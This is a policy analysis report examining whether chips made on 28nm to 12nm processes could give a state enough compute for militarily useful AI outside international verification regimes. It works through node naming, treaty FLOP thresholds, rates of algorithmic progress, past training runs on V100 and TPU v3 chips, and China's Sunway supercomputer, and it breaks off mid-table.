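# Can mature-node chips supply militarily useful AI compute?

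## What mature-node chips are, and why AI agreements have to judge them

A mature-node chip is made with a manufacturing process several generations behind the newest. Such processes are in everyday use. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of the world's advanced AI chips, still offers its 28nm process for consumer electronics, home entertainment and internet-connected household devices.

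Proposed international agreements on AI mostly concern the advanced chips that companies use to train and run large AI models. But even if an agreement banned some kinds of AI work and inspectors knew where every advanced chip was, a state could still design AI chips for an older manufacturing process and make them in an undeclared factory. The verifier (whoever checks compliance) would then have to judge whether those untracked chips could do the banned work, how long it would take, and whether anyone would notice.

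### Why agreements track leading-edge chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favour locating AI computing power by tracking chips through their supply chain rather than by searching for secret data centres. Secret data centres may be hard to detect, and advances in distributed training let many sites work as one. Chips are also closer to the activity that an agreement regulates, and few companies can make them. Inspectors would count the chips at a starting date or as they leave the factory, then monitor them through visits, cameras or a mechanism on the chip that reports its location.

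This argument depends largely on the small number of makers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from a research group that measures AI computing, traces nearly all leading-edge AI chips to TSMC. TSMC's most advanced processes require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print the finest circuit patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. Huawei is a partial exception. Its Ascend chips, roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025, come from a separate manufacturing chain that it developed after US export controls restricted its access to TSMC.

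The notes to a draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI, make the same case. The drafters estimate that TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced AI processors, and that only two or three plants can run the 5nm process behind most AI chips. They conclude that such a supply chain would be relatively easy to monitor and hard to copy in secret.

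That conclusion is reasonable for the leading edge but not for older processes. A 28nm or 14nm production line needs only older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, not EUV ones, and many more factories run such lines. The drafters also suggest that inspectors recognise AI chips by their large HBM capacity and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. An AI chip from a hidden factory would need the matrix circuits, but its designers might manage without HBM. *Is a pause enforceable* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and treats the detection of hidden capacity as the determining sub-problem.

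### Process nodes and their names

*How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie, divides the process into three stages: design, fabrication and packaging. Designers draw up the circuit. A chip factory, or fab, builds it in layers on a silicon wafer. A packaging plant then cuts the wafer into individual chips, called dies, tests them and encases them, often with memory alongside. Designers work from a kit of data that the fab supplies for one specific process, so a state could not have a 28nm fab build a current NVIDIA chip from its existing blueprint. The state's engineers would have to produce a new physical design, and designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer.

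A process node is one generation of this manufacturing technology, named by a length in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). According to Samuel K. Moore's *The Node Is Nonsense* (2020), the name matched two dimensions that happened to be nearly equal until the mid-1990s. These were the gate length, which is the gap that current crosses inside a transistor, and the metal half-pitch, which is half the distance from the start of one wire to the start of the next. Each generation cut both by about 30 percent, which roughly halved the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5) and doubled the number that fitted on a chip.

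Later the dimensions diverged, but the industry kept the naming habit. EDACafe (2020) reports a complaint from the industry's own roadmap writers that each new node's name was simply 70% of the previous one. Starting at 28 and repeatedly multiplying by 0.7 gives, after rounding, 20, 14, 10, 7 and 5.

The physical dimensions look quite different from the node names. Intel's 22nm transistors of 2011 had 26nm gates and a 40nm half-pitch, as Moore notes. In one of TSMC's 28nm processes, the smallest distance from one transistor's gate to the next was 120nm, according to TechInsights' *A review of TSMC 28nm Process Technology*. The industry roadmap gives 48nm for the same distance at the 5nm node. Going by the names, features shrank more than fivefold between 28nm and 5nm, but this distance, which helps to set how tightly transistors can pack, shrank by a factor of two and a half.

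Node names are imprecise at the leading edge too. Gwennap complains in *Nanometer Nonsense* that both leading chip foundries let customers advertise 5nm technology as a 4nm process. An agreement that banned "chips below 16nm" would therefore need to define that limit by a physical quantity inspectors could measure, such as gate pitch or the number of transistors per square millimetre.

Below, "mature node" means any process from 28nm to 12nm, and "leading node" means the 5nm class and anything newer. The 7nm class falls between them.

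### Flat and upright transistors

The mature range includes one large technical step, from planar transistors to FinFETs. A transistor is a switch in which a voltage on the gate either lets current flow through a channel or blocks it. In a planar transistor, the kind used in TSMC's 28nm process, the channel lies flat in the silicon and the gate sits on top. As the channel gets shorter, the gate controls it less well, and current leaks through even when the switch is off. In a FinFET, the channel stands upright as a thin fin, so the gate can wrap around three sides of it.

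TSMC's *Transistor Structure* dates the company's change to FinFETs to 2014, with its 16nm process, and credits them with a significant cut in supply voltage. The energy of each switching event rises with the square of that voltage. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2013), the TSMC engineers who presented the 16nm process, reported that it had twice the logic density of the company's 28nm planar process and either over 35% more speed or over 55% less power. A designer can also choose a mixture of the speed and power gains, but can't have both in full.

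Below 16nm, the names again overstate the progress made. TSMC's 2017 annual report described its 12nm process as the latest member of the 16nm family. This report therefore groups the 16nm, 14nm and 12nm processes into one FinFET class and treats 28nm as the older planar class. Export rules that draw a line at 16/14nm roughly follow this division.

### Which chips sit on which node

NVIDIA's data-centre processors are the easiest reference points, because the same company built comparable products on successive nodes. The figures below come from NVIDIA (2020) and NVIDIA (2022), except density, which is transistor count divided by die area. The H100's speed is for the chip as sold; NVIDIA's preliminary figure was 1,000.

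| Chip | TSMC process | Transistors (billions) | Die area (mm²) | Transistors per mm² (millions) | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 16nm | 15.3 | 610 | 25 | 21 |
| V100 | 12nm | 21.1 | 815 | 26 | 125 |
| A100 | 7nm | 54.2 | 826 | 66 | 312 |
| H100 | 4N (5nm class) | 80 | 814 | 98 | 989 |

Newer chips are even further from mature nodes. TrendForce (2026) reports that NVIDIA's Blackwell generation uses TSMC's 4nm process and that its successor, Vera Rubin, is in volume production on 3nm. NVIDIA says the Rubin processor joins two dies in one package, with a total of 336 billion transistors.

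The P100 and V100 pack their transistors almost equally tightly, as the density column shows, which supports treating 16nm and 12nm as one class. Yet the V100 is about six times as fast. Its die is a third larger, which explains a small part of the difference, but most of it comes from Tensor Cores, circuits for multiplying matrices that the P100 lacked. A large share of the progress in AI chips has thus come from better design, which can also be applied to chips made on older processes. The eightfold gap between the V100 and the H100 is therefore a poor measure of how much performance is lost by using an older node. Part of that gap comes from five years of learning how to build AI chips, and a state starting now would already have that knowledge.

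### Training, inference and the units of computing

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set them by training. In pre-training, the model processes a huge body of text or other data, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the model's errors in predicting that data. Post-training then adapts the pre-trained model through methods such as fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. Inference means running the trained model to get answers or actions.

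Many proposals, including Scher and Thiergart's, limit large pre-training runs. Scher and Thiergart do this because the size of a run sometimes serves as a proxy for risk, but they add that future agreements may need to cover post-training or inference. This matters for verifying military uses, because a state that already has a capable model needs chips to adapt and run it, and may never attempt a large pre-training run.

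The basic unit of computing work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A job's size is the total number of FLOP it requires, and a chip's speed is the number it can perform per second, written FLOP/s. The two units are easy to confuse because manufacturers write "TFLOPS" for trillions of operations per second.

Manufacturers quote a peak speed, which a chip reaches only if every arithmetic circuit is busy all the time. In practice, the circuits often wait for data from memory or results from other chips. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a real workload achieves. For the A100 and H100, NVIDIA also lists a peak twice as high for calculations in which half the numbers are zeros arranged in a certain pattern. Ordinary training does not have that pattern, so the table uses the lower, "dense" figure.

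The H100-equivalent is a unit for comparing the speed of different chips. It equals the peak speed of one H100, about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second. A V100 is about an eighth of an H100-equivalent.

Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) instead defines the unit by 8-bit operations, which use shorter, less precise numbers and run twice as fast on an H100. The choice hardly matters for recent chips, since an A100 is worth a little under a third of an H100 either way, but it matters a lot for older ones. The V100's matrix circuits do not handle 8-bit numbers, and NVIDIA rates it at only 62 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about a thirty-second of an H100. An analyst who changed the unit without noticing would credit the same warehouse of V100s with only a quarter as much compute.

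Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's cumulative AI computing capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, measured by 8-bit performance. Epoch AI also estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Smuggling is an alternative to building a hidden fab, and 100,000 smuggled H100s have the same combined peak 16-bit speed as nearly 800,000 V100s.

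### How many chips a job needs

One formula connects these quantities:

**chips needed = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds)**

A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would need 2,500 chips if each had a peak of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, slightly below a V100's, and ran at 40% utilisation for 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. Each chip would perform 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 10⁷ = 4 × 10²⁰ operations, and 10²⁴ divided by that is 2,500. With chips ten times as fast, close to an H100, the same run would need 250.

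A change in any term changes the number of chips needed proportionally. If weak links between the older chips held utilisation to 20%, the run would need 5,000 of them. If the state could wait a full year, the 2,500 chips would drop to about 800. A longer run can therefore substitute for better chips, at least until the finished model is too dated to be worth having. The formula accounts for memory and interconnect, the links that carry data between chips, only through utilisation. This makes utilisation the hardest term to estimate for a machine that nobody outside the programme has seen.

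To apply the formula to a hidden programme, an analyst first establishes how much computing counts as militarily useful and where proposed agreements set their thresholds. Models already trained on 16nm, 14nm and 12nm chips provide an empirical check. The analyst then estimates the speed and energy use of one older-node chip, how far stacked memory or wafer-sized chips can make up for larger transistors, and how much performance is lost by spreading a run across many weaker chips. The next estimates are cost, then power and cooling, which also affect how visible the cluster would be. Running and fine-tuning existing models needs a separate estimate because it places different demands on the hardware than pre-training does. Finally, the tools and materials a hidden fab can obtain limit how many chips it can make, and the analyst can use that limit to quantify a whole programme.

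## Deciding how much computing counts as militarily useful

How much computing a hidden programme needs depends on what the state wants from it. Keeping pace with the best AI developers takes hundreds of times more computing than rebuilding a strong model from 2025, and adapting a model that anyone can download takes even less than rebuilding one. An assessor therefore has to decide which goal to assume before counting chips.

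Treaty thresholds don't settle how much computing is militarily useful. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes military limits among the rules that states might want to verify. But it separates the question of whether a model used fewer than some number of operations from the question of whether that limit achieves what the negotiators wanted.

### Four things a state might want

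The most ambitious aim is to match the best models that any developer has. Those models keep improving, so a single training run would match them only briefly. Keeping up also takes much more computing than the final training run, because developers need computing to run experiments and serve their models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, or roughly three million H100-equivalents.

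A state could instead train a model from scratch to match an existing model's dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. This target is fixed, the programme's engineers know it can be reached, and the computing needed to reach it falls each year.

Post-training an existing open-weight model takes even less compute. The developer has already done the compute-intensive pre-training and published the model's parameters, so the state can start from those. Post-training can make a model much more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that have roughly the same pre-training loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text). GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning during post-training.

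Finally, a state may only want to run models, rather than train them, for military work such as sorting intelligence, operating software agents or guiding weapons. The relevant measure is then how many operations per second the chips can sustain, which a limit on total training compute doesn't restrict.

### What recent models took to train

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. The largest run it knows of is Grok 4, xAI's flagship model of July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If that trend had continued, the largest runs at the end of 2026 would use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This is probably somewhat high, because the projection starts from a record run. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) notes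 that developers often keep the real figures secret. In September 2025, the initiative's forecasters were still asking whether anyone would reach 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027.

Open-weight models have needed far less training compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. It describes these models as near-frontier in mid-2025, although Grok 4 used about a hundred times as much compute. Open-weight models have advanced since then, so these figures don't show how much compute the best one took in late 2026.

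Linking cyber operations to a number of FLOP is harder, partly because of secrecy about the strongest models. Another reason is that cyber skill draws on coding ability, which *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) lists among the things a model learns through reinforcement learning after pre-training. Lorica observes that advances in cybersecurity have accompanied falling pre-training loss, which links cyber skill to pre-training but doesn't show how much compute it requires.

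An assessor can still put rough bounds on the compute threshold for cyber operations. Scher and colleagues consider models at the 10²² FLOP scale innocuous so far, and expect a model to become dangerous only somewhere above 10²⁴ FLOP. Both judgements assume the algorithms of mid-2025. The flagship models of 2025, at 10²⁶ FLOP and above, mark the upper end. The range spans four orders of magnitude, which is too wide to present any single figure within it as a measured threshold.

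### What proposed agreements would forbid

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) tabulates the limits in eight proposals for AI agreements. Four include numerical limits: the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025); *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues; and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. The H100-equivalents in brackets are converted from FLOP/s.

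| Proposal | Training runs banned above | Training runs licensed or monitored above | Clusters banned above | Clusters licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ for post-training | 10²² FLOP | none | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100-equivalents) | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 100) |
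| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 100,000) | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 1,000) |

The bans' limits differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues want to stop progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all cognitive tasks. They argue that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous and that setting the limit too high would be disastrous, so they set it just below the near-frontier models of August 2025. This leaves a margin for better algorithms, but it would also forbid developers from repeating training runs they had already completed.

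The drafters set a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which 100 H100s at 40% utilisation would reach in about a month. By their count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and had released many of them openly. An agreement can't recall those models, but a post-training limit might stop people from modifying them heavily.

The smallest limits are based on what hobbyists own and what inspectors can find. Sixteen H100s, the cluster limit, cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would exceed it by accident. Running at 50% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, a cluster of that size would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose the cluster limit partly because clusters of fewer than 100 chips may become quite difficult to find.

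Al Ramiah and colleagues also treat compute as a stand-in for risk, because regulators can count it before anyone has trained the model. Tests for dangerous abilities would miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. Koopmanschap and Barten list Al Ramiah and colleagues' figure of 10²⁵ FLOP as a strict ban, but the original paper gives it as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny.

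The proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre both start licensing at 10²⁵ FLOP and ban runs only from 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice the compute of Grok 4. Their bans would have left every known model of 2025 legal while capping further growth. Both proposals also limit cluster speed, which delays any run that large. Dividing the compute threshold by the speed limit gives the minimum time a cluster just under the limit would need to reach the threshold. For Aguirre, that is 10²⁷ FLOP ÷ 10²⁰ FLOP per second = 10⁷ seconds, or 116 days. For Miotti and colleagues, it is just over three years. Both figures assume perfect utilisation, so real runs would take two or three times as long.

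None of these numbers was based on what an army or an intelligence service could use. A state could build a useful targeting or surveillance system with less than 10²⁴ FLOP, and could also use more than that to produce a mediocre chatbot with little military value.

The Scher draft's definition of an advanced chip matters more to a mature-node programme than any of the FLOP limits. The draft counts a chip as advanced if it is made on a 28nm or more advanced process, and it treats AI chips as a subset of advanced chips. An undeclared cluster of about 130 mature-node chips as fast as the V100 would therefore break the agreement, whatever the state ran on it.

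### How fast the requirement falls

Algorithmic progress means that reaching the same ability takes less training compute each year, because developers find better methods and better data. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years:

**compute needed = starting compute ÷ rᵗ**

Most estimates of *r* are around three, but some are much higher. Scher and colleagues use a threefold yearly fall, taken from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates: a halving every eight months (2.8-fold a year), about threefold a year, and a guess of about fourfold from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

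Other methods give much faster rates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute. It found yearly reductions ranging from twofold to 400-fold, with a median near tenfold, but describes the method as quite unreliable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) concluded that the compute requirement falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, and that relaxing some statistical assumptions could shift certain estimates by almost an order of magnitude.

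The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty. For each level of ability, the paper takes the models that set a new record for reaching it with the least compute and fits a line through them. By this estimate, the training compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. This measure is closer to a hidden programme's position than an average over all models, since the programme would be catching up with an ability that others already have. However, the weights given to the ability levels are subjective, and the scores are for finished models, so gains from post-training count as savings in training compute.

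The table below starts from an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and applies each rate for three years.

| Yearly fall | Source of the rate | FLOP needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 3× | Scher and colleagues | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 6× | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, high end | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 10× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median | 1.0 × 10²³ |
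| 16× | MIRI, low end | 2.4 × 10²² |
| 60× | MIRI, high end | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

If the computing needed falls threefold a year, a requirement one-fifth the size of Grok 4's training run shrinks to roughly the size of DeepSeek-R1's in three years. At tenfold a year, it falls to the post-training limit in the Scher draft. At sixtyfold, a single H100 could complete the training in two weeks, which is a good reason not to extend that rate over three years. For planning, threefold is a sensible central case and tenfold a sensible fast case.

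Some evidence suggests that a small programme would gain less than these rates imply. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed or replaced individual techniques in small models and measured how much extra compute it took to reach the same performance. At this scale they could account for an efficiency gain of less than 100-fold, whereas an earlier study had put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold.

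Most of the remainder, in their extrapolation, came from innovations that save more compute as training runs grow. The largest was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to the transformers behind today's language models. That switch cut the compute needed about 8-fold at one level of performance and 29-fold at a more demanding one. So a rate measured on frontier runs may overstate the gains available to a programme limited to 10²⁴ FLOP. But a state starting now would begin with transformers, and 10²⁴ FLOP is far larger than any run in those experiments.

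Gundlach and colleagues also left gains from better training data out of their totals because they thought the published estimates were too uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured those gains by training models with the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer recipes 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, that is about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year. Their runs were tiny, but the recipes and data were all public, so a hidden programme could have had the same gains.

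The newest measurements may point to faster progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports how well OpenAI's successive base models predict unseen text from the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the models' prediction loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

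Larger runs and better algorithms both lower the loss, so this figure doesn't translate into a value of *r*. A forum commenter, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* for a mundane explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then applied two years of research and a backlog of computing power almost at once. If so, the older estimates of *r* still hold. If new algorithms account for most of the improvement, the older estimates are too low for forecasts from 2026, and the tenfold case deserves more weight.

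An agreement could also slow algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on AI algorithms because a limit on hardware alone would still let AI improve through better algorithms. They note that progress can also come in jumps, and cite an estimate that the transformer alone saved about two years' worth of compute. A ban on published research would slow a hidden programme that depends on it, but would have less effect on a state with a strong research team of its own.

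### A fixed bar or a moving one

This analysis treats the dangerous ability as fixed, but rivals improve too. An attack that worked in 2025 may fail against a defender who has used better models to find and fix the same flaws. Frontier models have been improving quickly, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability.

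Suppose the compute used in frontier training runs keeps growing fivefold a year, while the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year. After three years, a programme limited to 10²⁶ FLOP could train models that would have needed 27 times as much compute at the start. But the largest runs would have grown 125-fold, and their developers would have the better algorithms too, so the programme would be further behind even though its models were much stronger.

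The success of cyber operations against a well-defended rival depends largely on how the attacker's AI compares with the rival's. Monitoring a population, sorting satellite images or attacking an old, unpatched industrial control system depends more on what the AI can do in absolute terms. Even where defence eventually wins, Scher and colleagues expect a period when AI systems can attack critical infrastructure before other AI systems have hardened all of it.

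The relative argument also assumes that the frontier keeps moving, which a strict agreement is meant to prevent. If the parties froze training at 10²⁴ FLOP, a hidden run of 10²⁶ would be a hundred times larger than any they could lawfully start. The large models they had already trained would protect them for a while, but each year of the freeze, a hidden programme with improving algorithms would come closer to matching those models. An inspector under a strict agreement should therefore use the absolute bar, while an analyst following an open race has better reason to use the relative one.

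Pachocki proposes basing shared safety limits partly on a model's loss, which would automatically account for better algorithms. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes shared measures but warns that the loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Outsiders also cannot measure the loss of a hidden programme's models. Inspectors can at least estimate how many chips a factory could have made, and from that the largest training run those chips could support.

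### Four reference workloads

The estimates for mature-node chips use four sizes of training run, each ten times the last.

| Workload | Comparable models | Place in proposed agreements |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | A third of DeepSeek-V3 | The ban proposed by Scher and colleagues |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Two to three times DeepSeek-R1; the largest models of 2023 | The ceiling in Al Ramiah and colleagues; licensing starts for Miotti and colleagues and for Aguirre |
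| 10²⁶ FLOP | A fifth of Grok 4 | Under licence for Miotti and colleagues and for Aguirre |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Twice Grok 4; on trend, below the largest runs of late 2026 | The ban proposed by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre |

At 40% utilisation, the smallest workload, 10²⁴ FLOP, would occupy about 80 H100s for a year, and the largest, 10²⁷ FLOP, about 80,000. A state trying to match the frontier needs at least 10²⁷ FLOP now, and more each year. A state rebuilding a known ability could start with 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, depending on the ability and how long it will wait for better algorithms. Post-training at the 10²³ FLOP limit takes a tenth of the compute of the smallest workload, so any programme that can manage 10²⁴ FLOP can also heavily modify an open-weight model.

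## What has already been trained on 16nm, 14nm and 12nm chips

Around 2020, OpenAI, Google and DeepMind trained some of the largest language models of the day on 12nm and 16nm chips. Each run used between a third and a half of the compute in the smallest of the four reference workloads, 10²⁴ FLOP. The chip counts and durations are public, so an analyst can test an estimating method on these runs before applying it to a factory that hasn't been observed.

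### GPT-3, LaMDA and Gopher

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on V100s in a Microsoft cluster, using 300 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) reports that the training used 10,000 V100s for 14.8 days. OpenAI measured an average of 24.6 trillion operations per second per chip, about 20% of the peak of 125 trillion. Multiplying chips, speed and time gives 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. A common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, gives the same total without using any hardware figures.

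The other two models were trained on the TPU v3, a 16nm accelerator that Google designed for its own data centres. Its peak of 123 trillion operations per second nearly equals the V100's. According to *LaMDA* (2022), Google pre-trained the LaMDA dialogue model on 1,024 of these chips in 57.7 days, at 56.5% utilisation, using 3.55 × 10²³ FLOP. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 5.54 × 10²³ for the same model. To do that much work in the reported time, the chips would have needed to run at 88% of their peak, far higher than in any other run described here, so the original figure is safer to use.

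*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud et al., 2021) reports that training DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher occupied 4,096 TPU v3s for 920 hours in late 2020 and took 6.31 × 10²³ FLOP. That total includes repeated work, because the chips had too little memory to keep all their intermediate results and had to recalculate some later. This added 33% to the computing without training the model any further. By the six-operations rule, the useful work came to about 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP, which puts utilisation at about 30%, compared with 38% when the repeated work is counted.

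| Model | Chip | Number of chips | Days | Training FLOP | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | V100 (12nm) | 10,000 | 14.8 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 20% |
| LaMDA | TPU v3 (16nm) | 1,024 | 57.7 | 3.6 × 10²³ | 56.5% |
| Gopher | TPU v3 (16nm) | 4,096 | 38 | 5.0 × 10²³ useful; 6.3 × 10²³ with recalculation | 30%; 38% with recalculation |

Gopher appears to be the largest documented run done entirely on chips of this class. Two other large runs of the period also used newer chips. DeepMind trained Chinchilla, described in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), with the same amount of compute as Gopher, but on both the TPU v3 and its 7nm successor. Baidu trained the 260-billion-parameter model in *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (2021) on both V100s and Huawei's 7nm-class Ascend 910s.

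The largest publicly documented training run on these chips used about half of 10²⁴ FLOP, but nothing in the Gopher run suggests a technical limit there. DeepMind stopped when it reached its planned 300 billion tokens. At the same rate, Gopher's 4,096 chips would have completed 10²⁴ useful FLOP in 76 days, and a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in about 230 days.

### How busy the chips were

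The V100 and the TPU v3 have almost the same peak speed, yet LaMDA's utilisation on the TPU v3 was nearly three times GPT-3's on the V100. The V100 can do much better than 20%. *End-to-end Adaptive Distributed Training on PaddlePaddle* (2021) reports 512 V100s running at 48.65% of their peak on a model with 146 billion parameters. At that rate, 512 V100s could have trained GPT-3 in about 117 days. However, the figure comes from a speed test, not a finished training run, and it is easier to keep 512 chips busy than 10,000.

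Patterson and colleagues list four other TPU v3 runs, which reached 28% to 39%. Newer chips don't guarantee better figures. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady pre-training on NVIDIA's B300, a far more advanced chip, although its model's structure differs from GPT-3's. For a competent programme using older-node chips, 30% is a reasonable central assumption, with 20% and 50% as the low and high cases.

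Limited memory explains part of the loss. Recalculation took 17% of Gopher's running time, an overhead that Rae and colleagues consider immense and say more memory on the chips would reduce. Communication was less of a problem, as splitting the work within groups of 1,024 chips added only about 10% overhead because the TPU v3 has fast links to neighbouring chips.

Other difficulties with older chips came from their design and had little to do with the manufacturing process. The V100 cannot use bfloat16, a number format that covers a wider range of values than the older 16-bit format and makes training more stable. *RedPajama* (2024) trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on the V100s in Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. It had to use the older format and rescale numbers during training to keep it stable. Summit's six-GPU machines also made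 it awkward to divide the model among the chips. But Gopher used bfloat16 on a 16nm chip, and a state designing its own accelerator could include the format from the start.

Summit had 27,648 V100s, with a combined peak performance equal to about 3,500 H100s. At 30% utilisation, they could have completed 10²⁵ FLOP in just under four months. The RedPajama models were much too small to test whether the whole machine could sustain that rate.

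### The Sunway supercomputer

The new-generation Sunway supercomputer in Wuxi, China, also known as OceanLight, is the nearest precedent for a state building its own large cluster on an older node. The Next Platform's *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech* describes the machine's SW26010-Pro processor as a 14nm chip made by SMIC, a Chinese contract chipmaker. Each processor has 390 cores and a peak of about 55 trillion 16-bit operations per second, less than half that of a V100.

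The machine's memory and network are modest too. Each processor has 96 gigabytes of DDR4 memory in place of HBM, and can move data to and from it at about a third of the V100's rate. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025), which used the machine for combustion research, reports that it has 102,400 processors and that the upper levels of its network can carry only three-sixteenths of the traffic that the processors below them could send.

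In 2022, researchers from Alibaba, Tsinghua University and other Chinese institutions described BaGuaLu, a system for training very large models on this computer. They ran it on 96,000 processors, almost the whole machine, with more than 37 million cores in total. On a 14.5-trillion-parameter model, it reached about 1 EFLOPS (10¹⁸ operations per second) in mixed precision, which uses 16-bit numbers for most of the arithmetic and 32-bit numbers where accuracy matters more. That is about 19% of the processors' combined 16-bit peak, close to GPT-3's utilisation, despite the slower memory and the restricted network.

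Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese Supercomputers Break Exascale Barrier* reports a similar figure, relaying a single unnamed source's claim that two Chinese machines sustained about 1.05 EFLOPS in March 2021. That figure comes from Linpack, a standard supercomputer test that uses 64-bit arithmetic, and doesn't measure how fast a machine trains AI models.

BaGuaLu showed that about 96,000 domestically designed 14nm processors could together hold an enormous model and run its training steps, but it did not present a fully trained model whose quality matched its size. The parameter count is also a poor guide to the computing involved, because BaGuaLu used a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the model. Google's Switch Transformer, another mixture-of-experts model, had 1.5 trillion parameters, more than eight times as many as GPT-3. Yet Patterson and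 colleagues estimate that its training took 8.2 × 10²² FLOP, about a quarter of GPT-3's.

The developers also reported that BaGuaLu could train models of 174 trillion parameters. The Next Platform could not see how so large a model would fit in memory, but its calculation assumes that the 14.5-trillion-parameter model had filled the machine. Gopher needed about ten bytes of memory per parameter for its parameters and the associated training data. At that rate, 174 trillion parameters would need about 1.7 petabytes, and the 96,000 processors have 9.2 petabytes in total. Intermediate results would need additional memory, but the model could plausibly fit. That doesn't mean the machine could train it in a useful time.

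For a verifier, the sustained speed matters more than either parameter count. At 10¹⁸ operations per second:

| Job | FLOP | Time |
|---|---|---|
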